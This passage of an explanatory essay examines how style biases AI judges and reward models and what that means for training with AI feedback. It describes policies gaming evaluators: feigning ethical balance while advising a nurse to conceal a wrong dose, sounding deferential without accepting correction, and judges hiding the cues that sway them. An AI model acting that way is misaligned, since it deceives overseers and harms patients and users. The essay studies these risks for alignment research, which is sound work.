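Some flip tests avoid this problem because the change provably preserves the substance. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) ran such tests on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that already evaluates positions far better than people and rates them from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In a position without pawns or castling, turning or mirroring the board doesn't affect who is winning. Across 200,000 such positions, the program's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The estimated chance of winning changed by up to 69%.

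Letting the chess program search eight times as many positions cut the number of inconsistencies by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The decline was almost a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each further eightfold increase should bring a similar reduction. If language evaluators follow the same pattern, their sensitivity to style will keep falling without ever reaching zero. The chess result is the closest available measurement of a trend above human level, but language evaluators, unlike the chess program, depend on labellers whose tastes could set a lower limit on that sensitivity.

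Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to search for positions that confuse the program. It found up to nine times as many large inconsistencies as random sampling did, enough to cancel the benefit of eight times more search. A policy in training searches for an evaluator's weaknesses in a similar way, so failure rates on randomly chosen answers would understate how often it encounters them. This difficulty is in addition to the proof that fixed test answers can't show whether a bias has been removed or relocated.

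An evaluator can also pass a flip test and still be wrong. One that always prefers the worse answer, whatever its tone, would have an excess of zero.

### Proofs, research ideas and moral advice

The outlook is best where something other than the evaluator can check the answer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the mathematician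 Michael Rubinstein (2026), confirmed it with separate computer checks, along with a later version of only 76,000 lines. Both versions passed, although the first was more than 200 times as long. Prose, tone and reputation don't affect a proof checker's result either, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

A checkable task gives this protection only if someone runs the check. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studies AI judges that assess whether code is correct without a reference version. Such a judge may react to variable names or comments that don't affect what the program does, just as it may react to an essay's layout.

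Research ideas are harder to check, since finding out whether one works can take months. Ji and colleagues took 600 ideas from published papers and had a model write 15 variants of each. Some variants changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims. Others removed supporting evidence, introduced a logical flaw or added substance. The researchers therefore knew which version was stronger without knowing how good the original idea was. The table shows how four judges performed when given no background literature.

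| Judge | Average change in score from style alone | Stronger version scored higher | Strong, plain version beat weak, flashy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.78 | 86% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.31 | 51% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 76% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.35 | 2% | 1% |

The larger Qwen model was much less sensitive to style than the smaller one, but it was also much worse at noticing substance. Ties count as failures in the last two columns, so it may often have given both versions the same score. An evaluator that gives everything the same score will pass any flip test. OpenReviewer, a model trained to write scientific reviews, was an extreme case. When it also received a fixed set of papers from the idea's field, style changed its scores by only 0.08 on average, but it never scored the stronger version higher.

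The larger Qwen model could recognise substance better than these figures suggest. When told to consider the influence of style before scoring, it gave the stronger version a higher score in 76% of pairs, up from 51%, though its style sensitivity also rose, from 0.31 to 0.48. The same instruction lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's recognition of substance from 76% to 48%.

Some of the measured style sensitivity is probably legitimate. Ji and colleagues averaged scores for five qualities, and style had the largest effect on clarity, where presentation is part of what the judge should assess. Style also had a considerable effect on feasibility, which is harder to defend. Research groups may use such scores to decide which ideas to pursue, and restyling the ideas changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty.

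Planted flaws could help test evaluators above human level, because the tester knows where each flaw is. But testers can plant only flaws they can think of, and a far more capable policy might make subtler mistakes.

For ethical and harm judgments, people can disagree about whether a tester has planted a flaw at all. Almost everyone would agree that removing the concern for the next patient makes the advice to the nurse worse, but people would disagree about whether giving more weight to loyalty towards the colleague does. No checker can settle that disagreement, and waiting for results helps only with the factual parts, such as whether reported errors become rarer.

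Progress in judging proofs and code is a poor basis for forecasting progress in judging moral advice, because developers can train an evaluator on millions of checked proofs and correct it whenever a neat layout misleads it, but they have no comparable supply of checked moral verdicts. An evaluator that learns to look past presentation in proofs and code might still do so in moral advice, although models' scores in mathematics and coding did not predict their results on *MoReBench*.

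## What follows for alignment that relies on AI feedback?

Developers already use AI verdicts to teach models how to behave, including on ethical questions that have no answer key. An evaluator can judge most of these questions well and still be an unsafe training signal, because the model being trained can learn to exploit even a small weight the evaluator gives to style. The harm depends on which weaknesses remain and whether anyone can notice them.

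### How developers use AI feedback now

The best-known method originally had two stages. In the first, Bai and colleagues had a model criticise and revise its own answers, then trained it to imitate the revisions. In the second, a model chose the better of two answers, and its choices became the preference labels for reinforcement learning.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles for this kind of training with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that describes the values the company wants its main models to have and explains the reasons behind them. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude itself uses the document to produce training data for future versions, including conversations in which the constitution might matter, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers.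 Only the rankings are judgments of answers, and the rest of the data serves as examples. The announcement gives no figures for how much of the training depends on each.

Other developers also use AI verdicts in training, including the team behind the open Apertus models.

Askell and colleagues mostly ask for good judgment and keep strict rules for a few dangerous cases, such as help with a bioweapons attack. They acknowledge that this gives up some advantages of rules, which make violations easier to identify and models harder to manipulate. The choice probably affects evaluators too, because style has the most influence on close calls. Whether an answer helps someone build a weapon is a fairly narrow question, but advice to the nurse about the wrong dose may have several defensible versions.

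### Can verdicts specify human values?

Many early writers on AI risk feared that nobody could describe human values precisely enough for an AI to pursue them safely. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building. A genie can grant this wish without keeping her alive, because the wish leaves out most of what the person wants.

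Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made this part of the problem much easier. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant. Barnett expected that developers could soon ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate specification of human values, meaning one about as good as an ordinary person's judgment. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values, and treated getting an AI to care about them as a separate problem.

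AI feedback nearly puts this proposal into practice. If Barnett is right, improving evaluators' moral judgment should improve the training target fairly directly.

In the discussion under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He thinks the hard part is getting the right values into an AI's preferences. His example also shows a problem for AI feedback. People's approval depends partly on style, so a model that predicts approval perfectly will also predict the effect of style.

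Another commenter compared Barnett's proposal to a program that phones a random person and asks what is good. Such a program is short, but nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others objected that a language model built into an AI would have context that a stranger on the phone lacks. They have a good point about information, since an evaluator copied from the policy can often follow the policy's reasoning better than a stranger could. But the evaluator may also share the policy's mistakes.

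In the same discussion, Stephen McAleese made the related point that a reward model starts out as a pretrained language model, so it should contain whatever that model learned about human values. But under the inheritance argument, biased labels can still train it to reward an answer that it could identify as wrong.

In reply, Vojta Kovarik accepted that current language models care about people's preferences in some sense, but doubted that they do so robustly. A robust model would pursue what people value rather than their approval, and would still behave well under much stronger optimisation pressure.

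Barnett asks for a function that meets both standards, one that closely matches human judgments and "that can be optimized safely". GPT-4's sensible answers are evidence that it meets the first. The experiments on over-optimisation show that an evaluator can meet the first quite well without meeting the second.

An evaluator can usually choose the better advice and still make changing tone the easier way for a policy to gain reward. Suppose its score rises by 1 when moral advice becomes one standard deviation better, and by 0.1 when the tone becomes one standard deviation more confident. On ordinary dilemmas, the evaluator would usually choose the better advice. But a policy would gain more reward for the same effort by changing its tone if that were more than ten times as easy as improving its advice. Reducing the weight on tone to 0.01 raises that threshold to a hundred. If the policy can't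 improve its advice, changing its tone is the only way to gain reward, however small the weight on tone.

Barnett has a fair answer to part of this. He considered it unreasonable to demand better moral judgment from an AI than from people, and style sways people too, so human feedback has a similar weakness. But asking for an ordinary person's moral judgment a million times and rewarding whatever wins approval doesn't make that judgment safe. Barnett's case is stronger when a model occasionally gives advice on a plan than when its verdicts are the reward throughout a long training run.

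### What each outcome would teach a policy

If evaluators become almost insensitive to style, training would reward the plain and the warm answers to the nurse about equally. The remaining errors would be about ethics. For example, an evaluator might give too little weight to loyalty, and the policy would learn to do the same. Ethicists and experienced nurses could notice this by reading the advice, and their disagreement with the evaluator would be easier to interpret because tone would no longer be a likely cause. Users might still prefer warmer answers, which would give developers a commercial reason to train evaluators to favor warmth again.

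If a floor of style bias remains, the resulting error depends on which cues the evaluator favours or penalises. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested favoured confident wording, so they could teach a policy to give firm moral verdicts where an honest adviser would hesitate. The judges of 2026 often mark answers down for emotional tone and for invented citations. Training on their verdicts could make advice colder, or discourage a policy from citing even real sources if the judges penalise references in general.

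Users would probably notice coldness quickly but have more trouble noticing false confidence, because they usually ask for advice when they don't know the answer. If the floor comes from the tastes of the people who labelled the data, users who share those tastes are especially unlikely to object. People from another profession or culture would be more likely to notice the problem, as would developers who compare evaluators trained on different labels. Comparing an evaluator with its predecessor might reveal little, since the older model may have helped produce the newer one's training data and passed on the same tastes.

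Such a preference could affect more than tone. Askell and colleagues expect narrow training to have broad effects on a model's character. A model trained to recommend professional help even when that isn't in the person's interest might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. By the same reasoning, a model rewarded for confident advice might learn to value sounding sure over being right.

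The worst errors would come from a policy that exploits whatever the evaluator still gets wrong. It might learn to appear ethically careful, writing an answer that lists everyone affected and weighs each person's interests, but then tells the nurse to keep quiet about the wrong dose. The evaluator would reward the apparent balance, and the nurse might be relieved. The harm would fall on the next patient, who would never see the advice. A second evaluator might not help, since policies have learned tactics that also misled judges they weren't trained against. A hospital that tracked its reported errors might notice a change, but would have trouble tracing it to an AI model.

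As a fallback in case training goes wrong, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to put human oversight above its other values for now, because training is "still far from perfect" and could produce a model with harmful values or mistaken views. People can repair such errors if they notice them and Claude accepts correction. But developers also have to train Claude to accept correction, so an evaluator that rewards deferential wording could produce a model that only sounds willing to accept it.

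### Correcting the evaluator

Changing a judge's prompt costs little and requires no new training. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested nine prompting strategies, including a plain prompt, on five judges. The others included swapping the order of the answers, scoring them on five criteria, reasoning step by step, and taking a vote. A combined strategy used one prompt for both criterion scores and reasoning, ran it with the answers in each order, and counted the result as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

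Soumik measured sensitivity to formatting with pairs of answers that had the same content, one with headings and lists and the other in plain prose. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted version minus the share in which it chose the plain one. With a plain prompt, the score was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time.

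As in the apology test, the paired answers had the same content, so these scores could overstate the effect on ordinary answers.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the formatting bias the most, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. No strategy reduced the preference for longer answers in every judge that had it. Claude already slightly preferred shorter answers, so a correction designed for the other judges could have made its bias worse.

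The table shows how often each judge agreed with the correct or human-preferred verdict. MT-Bench contains ordinary chat answers, while many of the worse answers in LLMBar look more impressive than the better ones.

| Judge | MT-Bench: plain prompt | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: plain prompt | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 65% | 70% | 74% | 87% | 78% |
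| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 66% | 71% | 80% | 83% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 66% | 66% | 84% | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 65% | 66% | 73% | 76% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 66% | 70% | 67% | 71% | 54% |

The combined strategy made Claude agree with people much more on MT-Bench, but Claude's formatting bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A developer who checked only agreement with people would have thought the bias was shrinking. Better agreement on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge has become less sensitive to style.

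Several judges did worse on LLMBar with the combined strategy, at least partly because it produced ties. One answer in each LLMBar pair is clearly better, so a tie always counts as an error. In training, a tie may be less harmful than a wrong verdict, because developers can discard a tie, while a wrong verdict pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Soumik's accuracy figures may therefore understate how much swapping the order of the answers helps when the verdicts serve as a reward.

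For reward models, developers can edit the scoring step directly. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, did this without retraining the rest of the model. A typical reward model turns an answer into a list of internal features, $h$, and calculates its score as $w^\top h$ plus a constant, where $w$ is a list of weights. The researchers defined seven attributes, namely length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. For each one, they found a direction $C$ in the features that varied with the attribute, then removed part of the weight along it:

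$$w' = w - \lambda \frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

(The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator.) When $\lambda = 0.5$, the edited score changes half as much with movement along $C$, and when $\lambda = 1$, it doesn't change at all. For each new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores. It then combines the most relevant edits. This step needs no labels showing which answers are better.

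Editing five reward models raised their average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, came on a set of human votes in which style and preference conflicted. Before the edits, the models followed style so often that they did worse than chance on this set. Afterward, they still identified the preferred answer only about half the time, no better than chance.

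Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained two small policies against one of these reward models, before and after editing it. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the policies' answers from 1 to 10, and rated their unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
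| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

This evidence is useful because few studies of such corrections examine the answers that training produces. The edited reward avoided most of the extra length and reduced sycophancy with no apparent loss of quality. But another AI model judged the quality, and it might have rated shorter answers higher just for being short. The comparison also leaves out the policies' confidence, which rose in an earlier experiment when developers penalised length. And the reward model used for training had gained the most from editing on two of the three benchmarks, so other reward models might benefit less.

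The researchers chose the strength of each edit so that accuracy on held-out preference labels would not fall by more than a fixed amount. If labellers share the model's bias towards confidence, removing that bias lowers this accuracy, and the rule may stop the edit too early. The method also can't correct for an attribute missing from its list, such as the sympathy in the nurse's warm answer.

These corrections can be used alongside others, such as counterfactual training data, retraining on the policy's new answers, and debate. The evidence supports using them to reduce known biases, but it does not support treating a corrected evaluator as safe to optimise against without limit.

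### Why reading the explanations is a weak check

Developers might hope to catch a biased judge by reading the reasons it gives. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this approach on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers added false labels about who wrote each text and when, then swapped the labels.

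GPT-4o chose the first answer to everyday questions 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the same answers 42% of the time. Preferring recent answers can be reasonable, since a newer explanation may sometimes be more accurate. But neither judge mentioned any label in its explanations, and both justified their choices by qualities such as clarity and completeness.

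*The Judge Who Never Admits*, a larger study by the same three researchers and two others, found some exceptions among six judges. On the everyday questions, 57% of Qwen3-235B's explanations mentioned the date labels, but swapping the labels still moved its choices by 32 percentage points. Labels about the authors' ethnicity appeared in 46% of its explanations, although they hardly affected its choices. Whether a judge mentions a cue is therefore a poor guide to whether the cue influenced it.

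Averaged over all the judges and labels, the labels moved choices more on stories than on everyday questions (about 23 points compared with 18), but the judges mentioned them less often in their explanations (2% compared with 10%). Swapping the dates on stories moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates. Moral advice may be closer to stories than to everyday questions, since it often has no single right answer.

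The judges were told to consider correctness and clarity and to give only a brief reason, so longer explanations might reveal more. These judges are also older models, and the cues were labels rather than changes in style. Still, a developer who reads that the nurse's warm answer was "clearer" learns little about whether its warmth decided the verdict, and could test that better by removing the warmth and asking the judge again.

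### Training with fewer verdicts

Developers can also teach by example, which gives the policy fewer chances to learn what an evaluator rewards. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes training older Claude models on a small set of conversations in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas. Although the examples contained only conversations, the training reduced the rate of misbehaviour to about zero on a separate test in which the model used tools on its own and faced a dilemma itself. Training on AI-written documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, also helped.

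The test depends on what the model does with its tools, so a more pleasing tone is unlikely to explain the improvement. Training on cases similar to the test also improved the score, but not the results on separate audits. The content of the examples therefore mattered, and a good score on one test could reflect learning that does not carry over to other cases.

Teaching by example doesn't remove evaluators entirely. If developers generate many conversations and keep those that an evaluator ranks highest, they still select for its preferences, though less intensely than in a long reinforcement learning run. The policy may also copy the tone of AI-written examples along with their reasoning. If a small set of conversations can improve behaviour in very different situations, a flaw in those conversations might spread just as widely.

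It is unclear how often training spreads this far. Kutasov and colleagues described their result as surprising, so it may be unusual. If training generalises poorly, bad habits would spread less, but a model's good advice to the nurse would also be weak evidence of how it would act if it ran the ward's records. Developers would have to test the model in each setting, probably with AI evaluators. Using these evaluators for testing would be safer than using them for training, as long as developers kept the verdicts out of the reward and did not repeatedly use the same test scores to choose training methods.
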